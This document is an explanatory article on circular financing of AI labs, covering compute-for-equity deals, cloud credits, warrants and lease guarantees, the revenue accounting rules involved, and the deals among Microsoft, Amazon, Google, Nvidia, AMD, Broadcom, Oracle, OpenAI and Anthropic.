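# Cloud credits and circular compute-for-equity deals in the financing of AI labs

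## How an investment in an AI lab comes back as payment for computing

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, which spends the money, directly or through other companies, on the supplier's products. This has become a common way to pay for artificial intelligence (AI). AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, need far more compute (the chips, data centres and cloud services that train and run models) than most of them can buy out of sales, and the companies that sell compute have provided much of the missing capital. Microsoft has funded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google have funded Anthropic, which makes Claude. In 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each announced a deal with OpenAI that combined shares with chip purchases.

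Critics of these deals say the supplier is paying for its own sales, while defenders say a rich supplier is helping a fast-growing customer, which is an old and legal practice. Which view is right depends on the terms of the deal, how the companies account for it, and whether the lab ever earns enough from its own customers to pay for the computing.

### Why the bill comes before the revenue

A lab pays to train a model before it can sell anything made with it, and it reserves data-centre capacity years before it knows how many customers it will have. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). It spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). The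 Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the company on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026 and a figure of $856 billion in July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

Anthropic is closer to covering its costs. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), an account of the prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing. But it had also committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future spending on compute and infrastructure. Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the capacity, an arrangement known as take-or-pay,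 while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) compares the commitments with about $10.8 billion of contracted sales that Anthropic still had to deliver as of June 2026. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for the research and development of future models, compared with $2.4 billion on serving customers.

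*Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) describes the chain of sellers in its simplest form: chipmakers such as Nvidia sell to cloud companies such as Microsoft, which rent computing to labs. Data-centre landlords have since joined the chain. According to Forlini, Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, and in the autumn of 2026 began signing leases with partners that find the land, power and buildings and then run the sites. The rent on those leases is $125.2 billion over five years. The chip designer Broadcom may provide $42 billion of financing for this arrangement, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. A single company can therefore be a lab's supplier, shareholder, lender, customer and competitor at once.

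### The forms a deal can take

Six forms recur, and large deals often combine several.

- In a credits-for-equity deal the supplier receives shares in the lab and gives cloud credits in return, meaning a prepaid right to use its cloud.
- A supplier can instead buy the shares for cash while the lab signs a spending commitment, a contractual promise to buy a stated amount of compute.
- The supplier may split its investment into tranches and release each one only when the lab has installed a further block of capacity.
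- With warrants the shares travel the other way. The supplier gives its customer the right to buy the supplier's own shares at a fixed price, often once the customer has bought enough.
- A supplier may lend money that the customer can spend only on the lender's product. Telecom equipment makers lent heavily to their own buyers in the late 1990s, a precedent that Becher (2025), in *Circular Financing Is Quietly Fueling the AI Boom*, compares with the AI deals.
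- Finally, a supplier can guarantee the lab's lease or loan. It pays nothing at the start, and the landlord or bank accepts a tenant it might otherwise have refused.

These deals differ in how much they restrict where the lab can spend the money. A lab can use cloud credits only with the provider that issued them. It can spend cash anywhere if the deal includes no spending commitment, although a lab that needs the investor's chips will probably buy them anyway. Morningstar's *What Are Circular AI Chip Deals, and Should Investors Be Worried?* treats customer warrants as less circular than a supplier's investment, because the customer doesn't have to spend its gain on the supplier's chips.

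### A worked example

In an invented example, a cloud company buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab must spend $8 billion of that money on the company's cloud. Delivering the computing costs the cloud company $4 billion. It has paid $10 billion for the shares, received $8 billion from the lab and spent $4 billion on delivery, so its net cash cost is $6 billion. Its accounts show $8 billion of revenue, $4 billion of profit on those sales and a stake bought for $10 billion. The lab has $2 billion left for salaries and other expenses.

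The cloud company reports a profit as it delivers the computing, but it reports a loss on the shares only when it acknowledges that the lab is worth less. If the lab fails after the company has reported $4 billion of profit, the company writes off $10 billion of shares. Its total loss is $6 billion, which is the cash it spent. Until the write-off, its accounts show the profit but not the loss.

If the cloud company instead invests $10 billion of credits that cost $5 billion to deliver, no money passes between the two companies. If the shares really are worth $10 billion, the cloud company can report up to $10 billion of revenue as the lab uses its credits, and it spends only $5 billion in cash to deliver them. The lab gets more computing but no money for wages.

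| Invented example, $ billion | Cash with a commitment | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Stated value of the shares | 10 | 10 |
| Cash paid to the lab | 10 | 0 |
| Revenue the investor reports | 8 | up to 10 |
| Cost of delivering the computing | 4 | 5 |
| Investor's net cash cost | 6 | 5 |
| Cash the lab keeps for other uses | 2 | 0 |
| Investor's true cost if it could have sold the same capacity to others | 10 | 10 |

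The last row covers the case where capacity is scarce. The net costs of $6 billion and $5 billion assume that the computing would otherwise have gone unsold. If other customers were waiting, the cloud company could have sold them the $8 billion of capacity and made a $4 billion profit. Instead it is down $6 billion, so the investment leaves it $10 billion worse off. The credits also leave it $10 billion worse off, because it spends $5 billion and forgoes a $5 billion profit. A supplier therefore pays full price for its stake unless it has idle machines, in which case it gets a discount. In a shortage, the lab may also value the reserved capacity above its list price, since cash alone might not secure any.

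### What the accounts show

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the revenue rules that American companies follow, and these rules affect whether a supplier can report sales it has funded itself.

When a customer pays in shares or warrants, the seller counts them as revenue, valued at their estimated fair value on the day the contract begins. Later changes in the share price do not affect revenue. Prince and Orrell (2025), in *Accounting for Share-Based Payment From Customers*, work through an example from FASB. A seller agrees to deliver 5,000 units at $100 each and will receive warrants worth $100,000 if it delivers them all within two years. The total price is $600,000, or $120 a unit. After delivering 3,000 units, the seller reports $360,000 of revenue, of which $300,000 has arrived in cash. FASB issued this clarification in September 2025 because some companies had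 been recording such warrants as soon as they signed a contract, while others waited until they had delivered. Companies must apply it in financial years that begin after December 15, 2026. Prince and Orrell caution that a company must first decide whether it received the shares as payment for goods or under a separate investment, which matters for AI deals because different rules may apply to an investment.

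Payments from a seller to its customer reduce the seller's revenue. Deloitte's *6.6 Consideration Payable to a Customer* explains this with a case much like a circular deal, in which a seller pays cash to a customer and gets it back as purchases. The rules generally forbid the seller from "grossing up" revenue by the amount paid. The same treatment covers credits, shares and warrants that a seller gives its customer. In the standard example, a retailer promises to buy $15 million of goods and the manufacturer pays it $1.5 million towards new shelving. The manufacturer must deduct 10 percent from the revenue on every sale, so the first $2 million it invoices becomes $1.8 million of revenue. RSM's *FASB issues guidance on share-based consideration issued to a customer* notes that warrants often vest only after the customer has bought a set volume, and the seller deducts their value at the grant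 date from its revenue.

Circular deals depend on an exception that lets a seller avoid deducting a payment for which it receives something distinct at fair value. In Deloitte's example, a seller pays a customer $1,000 for a service worth $600, and the surplus $400 comes off revenue. If the seller cannot estimate what the service is worth, all $1,000 comes off. Similarly, if the $10 billion of shares that the invented cloud company received were worth only $7 billion, the other $3 billion would look like a rebate, and revenue would fall from $8 billion to $5 billion. Deloitte's examples involve shelves, referral bonuses and gas-powered vehicles, so applying the rule to shares in a customer takes some judgement. Still, it makes reported revenue depend heavily on the value of a private company's shares, which have no daily market price.

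A supplier that guarantees its customer's borrowing must assess the guarantee separately to determine whether it has taken on a liability, whether it is still likely to collect what the customer owes, and whether it may end up accepting less than the contract price.

An investor's profit can also rise when a private lab sells new shares at a higher price. The investor may raise the value of its own holding to match and report the increase as income, though nobody has paid it anything. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon marked up its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to reflect "observable changes in price". Amazon's results for that quarter, *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year*, give net income of $62.6 billion, which includes $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, mostly from Anthropic. Operating income, the profit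 from Amazon's actual business, was $27.5 billion. But Amazon's free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, mainly because of its spending on AI infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). The gains on the shares appear on a separate line from cloud revenue, so readers can subtract them, but headlines about record profit usually include them.

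### Telling circular financing from round-tripping

Round-tripping means sending money out and back in order to report sales that have no economic substance. It is a much more serious charge than circular financing, though writers often use the terms as synonyms, as Becher does. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the buyer uses the product, whether money from outside the circle eventually pays for it, and whether the link between the funding and the sales is disclosed.

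A case now before the American courts involves transactions that would fail all three, though everything in it remains an allegation. Near Intelligence, a data company, went bankrupt in December 2023, months after listing its shares. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2026), in the first exchange of the scheme Near invoiced an advertising company called MobileFuse for $1,250,000, and MobileFuse invoiced Near for $1,185,569. Near paid first. MobileFuse then returned that money plus the $64,431 it really owed, and Near recorded the whole $1.25 million as revenue. The SEC alleges that the total overstatement was at least $37.3 million and that the defendants fabricated documents to deceive the auditors. According to *Executives Of Data Intelligence And Mobile Advertising Companies Charged*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office,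 Southern District of New York, MobileFuse booked only the net amount. The rule on payments to customers would have required Near to do something close to that.

Ordinary vendor financing passes all three tests. A manufacturer lends a customer the price of a machine, the customer runs the machine and repays the loan from its own sales, and the loan appears in the accounts. Such financing can still lose money without being fraudulent. Telecom lenders in the 1990s had buyers who took real equipment, but one adviser Becher interviewed argues that the loans had created the demand. Smith similarly argues that startups that buy from one another can inflate their sales by accident, legally and without any secret agreement.

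Most of the AI deals fall between these two cases. A lab that trains models on its investor's chips is using the product, but a supplier with influence over a customer could push it to buy more chips than it needs, for example to meet a quarterly sales target. Morningstar considered that plausible in principle but saw no sign of it, and said such moves typically end badly for chipmakers. Disclosure varies from deal to deal. The hardest thing to judge is whether outside money will pay for the computing, because a lab may spend its investors' cash in the early years of a contract and its customers' cash later, and some of Anthropic's compute contracts run for as long as twenty years.

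## Cloud companies that fund their customers: Microsoft, Amazon and Google

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's funding of OpenAI is the oldest of the large deals between a cloud company and an AI lab. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In January 2023 it announced a further investment over several years, which press reports put at $10 billion. Microsoft stated in a quarterly filing that by September 30, 2025 it had committed $13 billion in total and paid $11.6 billion of it.

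The news site Semafor reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion in cash, and that a significant part took the form of computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's filing gives one total for its funding without separating cash from credits, so the exact mix is unclear.

Since then the two companies have loosened their ties in stages. In January 2025 they replaced Microsoft's exclusivity with a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. On October 28, 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft's stake in the new company was about 27 percent, which the two companies valued at roughly $135 billion. In the same deal, Microsoft in effect exchanged its right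 of first refusal for OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, about nineteen times the total Microsoft had committed to invest.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again on April 27, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, but they still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026).

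Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share, in the financial year that ended on June 30, 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion on that date, according to Microsoft's annual filing, as reported in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). In the following three months, Microsoft recorded another $10 billion from OpenAI, which was about 11 percent of its revenue and more than it made from Xbox, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

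Microsoft's own investment cannot account for all its revenue from OpenAI, which in one year was almost twice what Microsoft had committed to invest since 2019. OpenAI also spent far more in 2025 than it took in from customers, so other investors have probably supplied much of the cash that reaches Microsoft. The financing is therefore less circular than it appears, but Microsoft's sales depend on OpenAI's ability to keep raising money.

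Amazon, a rival cloud company, is now one of those other investors. It bought $15 billion of OpenAI shares in the first quarter of 2026 and agreed to buy $35 billion more once OpenAI either meets certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States, according to a filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). OpenAI in turn committed to use about two gigawatts of capacity built on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, starting in 2027, as Amazon (2026) announced with its first-quarter results. (The industry measures data-centre capacity by the electrical power it draws.)

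### What Amazon and Google have paid Anthropic

Amazon began funding Anthropic in 2023 with convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. It had invested $8 billion this way by the end of 2025. In April 2026 it invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), over the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

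Published totals for Amazon's investment differ because some leave out its second $5 billion share purchase. The economist Dean Baker's *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026) gives a total of $13 billion, made up of $8 billion and the first $5 billion purchase. Amazon made the second purchase later in the same quarter, bringing its total to $18 billion as of June 30, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) lists all three amounts from Amazon's quarterly filing. The second purchase was part of the $20 billion offer and left $15 billion remaining.

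Amazon releases that $15 billion in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the companies' commercial agreements, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The money therefore becomes available at about the time Anthropic's bills from Amazon go up.

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. It also offered further funding that depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and on conditions in certain computing contracts with other companies. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets. If it missed them, Google could defer the money when Anthropic was most likely to need it.

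Sources disagree on the size of this further funding. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) put it at $30 billion in June, while Zinner, citing the October 26 prospectus, puts it at $20 billion, none of it drawn by June 30. Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the price of Anthropic's public offering. That amount equals the difference between the two figures, but Zinner treats the option as one that would reduce the $20 billion, so it may not explain the difference.

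Amazon has agreed to own no more than 12 percent of Anthropic, and Google no more than 14.99 percent, though each can waive its own limit. Any money that would take an investor over its limit stays in interest-free notes. Amazon already holds $6.2 billion of older notes that it could not convert into shares because of its limit. When those notes fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the loan by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements instead of receiving cash.

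The partners' shares also carry almost no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N stock, which is held mainly by strategic business partners and has no vote except where the law requires one. It generally becomes voting stock when a partner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. A company owned by Anthropic's co-founders has 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. Amazon and Google must therefore rely mostly on their contracts for influence over Anthropic.

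The lack of votes also limits public disclosure. A prospectus identifies principal shareholders and related parties by their voting shares, so those sections leave out Anthropic's biggest supplier-investors (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding it Up*). Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings for 2026 and found that Amazon names Anthropic, while Google's parent, Alphabet, refers only to "a private company".

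Microsoft and Nvidia joined Anthropic's investors in November 2025, with Microsoft agreeing to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Nvidia sells its chips to Anthropic's cloud suppliers, not to Anthropic itself, so the money it invests can return to it through those suppliers.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's prospectus lists its minimum purchase commitments to the three companies, which can be compared with their investments. The October 26, 2026 version listed $114.5 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. On November 2, Anthropic raised the Google figure to $121.3 billion to reflect changes to that contract through October. This brought the total to $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

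| Supplier | Invested in Anthropic | Further funding | Anthropic's minimum spending, as of November 2, 2026 | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18 billion by June 30, 2026 | $15 billion, tied to capacity | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | about $10 billion in 2026, plus earlier sums | $20 billion or $30 billion, tied partly to revenue | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
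| Microsoft | up to $5 billion, agreed November 2025 | none disclosed | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

These are take-or-pay contracts. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can leave any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, although it can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. By contrast, either side can end Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after initial periods that expire in January and March 2027, so Anthropic may never spend the full $120.5 billion.

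The three minimums make up about 31 percent of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had committed to compute and infrastructure by November 2. Forlini had earlier reported a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. The $895.4 billion excludes an additional purchase of Google's AI chips, known as tensor processing units (TPUs), for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost between $125 billion and $150 billion.

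### Broadcom's notes: paying rent with debt

Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt as payment for leased chips. No other deal in this section comes as close to paying for compute directly with securities. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee under an equipment lease, and Anthropic can issue Broadcom a note for the amount due instead of paying cash. Anthropic can't draw on the notes for cash or use them for any other expense, according to the contract described in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

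The notes carry 9 percent annual interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them while in breach. Interest compounds quarterly. After five years, a note for $1 billion of rent would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and about $1.90 billion at the higher one.

The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report. After a conversion, Broadcom would own part of Anthropic instead of having received cash rent for its chips. Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in its published financing agreements, so it is hard to estimate how many shares its suppliers might receive. Anthropic did not expect to issue any Broadcom notes before completing its public offering.

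This help could disappear when Anthropic needs it. Anthropic warned investors that certain defaults could make much of its lease debt due at once and restrict its use of the notes to pay. KSL reports that Anthropic is set to become the largest customer of Broadcom's chip design business in 2027. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Broadcom could also lose the business's biggest buyer while holding Anthropic's unpaid notes.

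In October 2026 Broadcom brought in other lenders. A new company will buy Broadcom equipment with $63 billion of financing from Blackstone and several banks, then lease it to Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Broadcom is providing a residual value guarantee, which means it will cover a shortfall if the equipment proves worth less than a stated minimum. The guarantee covers an amount equal to the senior debt, which has first claim on the assets. Broadcom can sell its chips for cash now, but it keeps much of the risk that they lose value.

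### How the investors earn their return

A cloud company that invests in Anthropic can earn money from computing contracts, fees on sales of Claude, and its Anthropic shares. For Amazon, the shares have mattered most so far. Anthropic's minimum commitment to AWS averages about $11 billion a year over ten years, or roughly 6 percent of AWS's annualized sales of $184 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon valued its Anthropic holding at $238.7 billion on September 30, more than twice the entire commitment.

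When customers buy Claude through a cloud company's marketplace, Anthropic pays that company a fee (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). These sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes. That is about $7.8 billion in six months. The cloud companies therefore benefit when Claude sells well, even though all three also offer competing models.

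In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic investment, more than AWS's entire operating profit of $14.2 billion. About $12.3 billion of the gain came from valuing its preferred shares at a newer price, and $4.5 billion from converting notes into shares. Amazon also had $23.9 billion of operating income, so the gain made up about two-fifths of its pre-tax income. Fortune (2026) put the share at more than half, which looks too high.

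These gains vary from quarter to quarter. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon adjusted the value of the preferred shares it holds by only $39 million in the third quarter. Amazon reported that its operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion that quarter, but its net income fell slightly, mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic.

Valuation involves a good deal of judgement. On September 30 Amazon carried its remaining Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic carried the same notes as a debt of $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal, because a company factors in its own creditworthiness when it values its debts, but Cape Fear Advisors found no explanation for a gap of $15.7 billion. The notes also become a larger liability for Anthropic as its shares gain value, which adds to its reported losses. Revaluing notes and similar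 instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss it reported for the first half of 2026.

### Are the suppliers paying Anthropic to buy?

Baker argues that a substantial part of the money Anthropic spends on computing from Amazon and Alphabet comes from those two companies. Some of it comes directly, through their investments, and the rest indirectly, because their backing persuaded other investors that Anthropic was a safe bet. He doesn't object to a company investing in a promising startup that is also its customer, but he argues that paying customers to buy your products is not a profitable business and that share prices don't reflect this. He calculates that Amazon's shares trade at 21 times its reported earnings but close to 40 times its profit from operations.

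The direct part of the argument fit Anthropic better in early 2025 than it does now. According to Zinner, Anthropic spent roughly twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of 2025. Even if all its revenue had gone towards those costs, investors would have had to cover about half. A year later, revenue had reached $16.3 billion and the same costs were 55 percent of it, or about $9 billion. Kahn's figures for the period add up to $12.1 billion, which is still less than Anthropic's revenue.

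Anthropic has also kept most of the money its investors gave it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion. The suppliers' money could not cover the new contracts in any case. By the largest published figures, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested or offered about $78 billion since 2023, not counting Google's earlier investments. That is less than a third of the $276.2 billion Anthropic must spend with them.

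Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from its funders, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy its models for their own use. Zinner's account doesn't give the amount. Sales through their marketplaces are different, because the buyers are mostly other businesses and the cloud company is only an intermediary. Baker's indirect argument is harder to test. Amazon's early support may well have attracted other investors, but nobody can observe how much Anthropic would have raised without it.

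His criticism could regain force if Anthropic's growth slows. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose about 47 percent from the previous quarter to $17.0 billion, but compute and infrastructure costs rose about 77 percent to $9.9 billion. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links this change to short-term purchases of computing. Commitments of $69.8 billion, not including salaries, fall due in the twelve months after September 30, slightly more than a full year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

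Anthropic has since gone public. It priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18 and expected the sale to close two days later (Anthropic, 2026). The shares began trading on November 19, and the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion of that was for Anthropic, before fees, and the rest was for existing shareholders who sold. Anthropic's proceeds would cover all the commitments due in the year after September 30, but they are less than a tenth of the $895.4 billion total.

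The offering also set a new price for Amazon's holding. At the end of September, Amazon valued its preferred shares at about $56.40 each. Revaluing them at $83 would add about $44 billion, more than Amazon's operating income in any quarter of 2026 so far.

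## OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD and Oracle, and the charge of round-tripping

In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced large deals with two chipmakers, Nvidia and AMD, and confirmed another with Oracle, a software company that also builds and rents out data centres. Much of the public argument about circular financing began in those few weeks.

### Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a non-binding letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. *Circular Financing*, by the venture investor Tunguz (2025), describes ten tranches of $10 billion, the first at a $500 billion valuation and the rest at OpenAI's valuation at the time of each investment. OpenAI planned to lease the chips instead of paying for them upfront. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that "most of the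 money will go back to Nvidia".

Even so, $10 billion would not have paid for a gigawatt of chips. Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, later estimated that each generation of systems at a planned OpenAI site in Ohio would bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion, according to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026). It is unclear how much of the site he meant. If he meant the first 4.25 gigawatts, Nvidia would sell $35 billion to $47 billion of equipment per gigawatt, and $10 billion would have covered 21 to 28 percent of that. If he meant all eight planned gigawatts, it would have covered 40 to 53 percent. Huang also spoke of a $600 billion sales opportunity through 2030 and about 12 gigawatts of OpenAI commitments. If those two figures belong together, Nvidia would sell about $50 billion of equipment per gigawatt, which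 makes the lower range more likely. OpenAI would have had to find the rest elsewhere, along with the money for buildings and power.

The companies never turned the letter into a contract on those terms. Instead, Nvidia bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares in a funding round that closed in March 2026. The stake is about 3.5 percent at the $852 billion valuation that State of AI gives for OpenAI.

### The Ohio guarantee

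Nvidia's next commitment to OpenAI was larger, but it was a guarantee and required no cash up front. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is building a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, which OpenAI will rent for 20 years. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia might also help finance $350 billion of chips for the site. In August Nvidia signed a guarantee capped at $105 billion. According to State of AI, Nvidia had scaled it back after investors objected to the risk.

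The guarantee covers part of the rent and power payments on the first 4.25 gigawatts. It takes effect in nine phases as SB Energy finishes each building, starting in 2028, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. It doesn't cover the chips. Nvidia must act if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease, or simply fails to pay. The landlord then looks for a new tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia pays the difference between what the landlord recovers and a guaranteed minimum value. If the minimum for one building were $20 billion and a new lease were worth $14 billion, for instance, Nvidia would owe $6 billion. Nvidia can also take over the lease, or put off the decision for up to a year while paying certain costs.

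OpenAI has promised to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, but the promise is weak protection. As State of AI points out, it falls due just when OpenAI has shown that it can't pay. State of AI goes a little too far in concluding that Nvidia could never collect, since a company can miss a payment and recover, and creditors of a bankrupt company often get something back. Under the form of guarantee attached to a quarterly filing by Nvidia (2026), Nvidia can't keep money it recovers by taking over the landlord's claim until the landlord has been paid in full. Nvidia also warns that it may not recover its losses promptly or in full.

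In exchange, the Ohio site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia also has an option to guarantee nearly four more gigawatts. At the same time, Nvidia (2026) announced a $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy. OpenAI had invested in SB Energy alongside SoftBank a few months earlier (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026). OpenAI therefore owns part of its landlord, and Nvidia, which guarantees OpenAI's rent, will too.

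Huang answered the charge of circularity by saying, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." It will if all goes well, but SB Energy has to borrow to build the site, and OpenAI has no investment-grade rating to support the loan. Nvidia's guarantee in effect lets SB Energy borrow against Nvidia's credit instead, and it ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory rating.

Huang's stronger argument is that other companies would want the site if OpenAI left, because so many run their software on Nvidia chips. State of AI replies that OpenAI would probably default during a wider slump, when a tenant for several gigawatts in rural Ohio would be hardest to find. Nobody has yet had to find a new tenant for a campus of this size, so there is no market price to go by. Nvidia also redacted the formula for the shortfall and omitted the schedule of minimum values, which makes its likely loss hard to estimate. Nvidia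 could survive the maximum loss of $105 billion, which equals about eight and a half months of cash from operations at the rate of the six months to July 26, 2026, when they produced $74.4 billion.

### AMD's discount, paid in shares

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival. As part of the deal, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI can claim the shares in stages. For each stage, AMD must have delivered more computing power and its share price must have reached a target, which rises to $600 for the last stage. OpenAI must also meet technical and commercial milestones.

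At $600 a share, the whole warrant would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for it. That comes to $16 billion per gigawatt. If AMD charged $35 billion per gigawatt, the low end of the range for Nvidia's first stage in Ohio, the shares would be worth almost half the price. OpenAI could sell them to stock market investors and use the cash to pay AMD for chips. AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company.

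Those shareholders might not mind, because a rise in AMD's share price to $600 would add about $700 billion to the value of their holdings. AMD had about 1.6 billion shares, which traded at about $165 just before the announcement. The discount is also less dependable than an ordinary rebate. If enthusiasm for AI fades and AMD's share price stays low, OpenAI gets fewer shares at a time when it would probably struggle to raise money elsewhere.

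AMD has to deduct the warrant from its revenue at the warrant's value on the grant date. The 160 million shares were worth about $26 billion at the price just before the announcement, and the conditions made the warrant worth less than that. AMD's reported sales would therefore reflect only a fraction of a $96 billion discount. No shares could vest until AMD delivered the first gigawatt, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026.

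### Oracle and a chain of debt

Oracle's contract is the largest of the three, at roughly $300 billion. It is also the least circular, because Oracle provides data-centre capacity but does not invest in OpenAI. Press reports in 2025 described a term of about five years starting in 2027. That works out to about $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

Oracle must spend long before OpenAI pays. It is buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for OpenAI's sites, according to a Bloomberg article that Smith quotes. It has borrowed heavily to do so, selling $18 billion of bonds in September 2025. In February 2026 it announced plans to raise another $45 billion to $50 billion that year by selling debt and shares.

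Most of the money flows in one direction, from OpenAI's customers and investors through OpenAI to Oracle, and from Oracle to Nvidia. Only Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI flows back, and it is a tenth the size of the Oracle contract. A stronger link between the companies is that each depends on the next one to pay. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe its lenders and would have to find other customers for the machines. Nvidia would already have been paid for the chips in those machines but would probably lose future orders.

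### Is this round-tripping?

The economist Paul Krugman has warned that money circling among AI companies could be a sign of a bubble. Smith responds to such warnings by separating two fears. The first is that the deals mislead investors by making sales look larger than they are. The second is that they tie the companies together, so that trouble at one spreads to the rest. Smith thinks the first fear depends on whether the deals are round-tripping or vendor financing. His example of round-tripping is two startups that secretly agree to buy advertising from each other.

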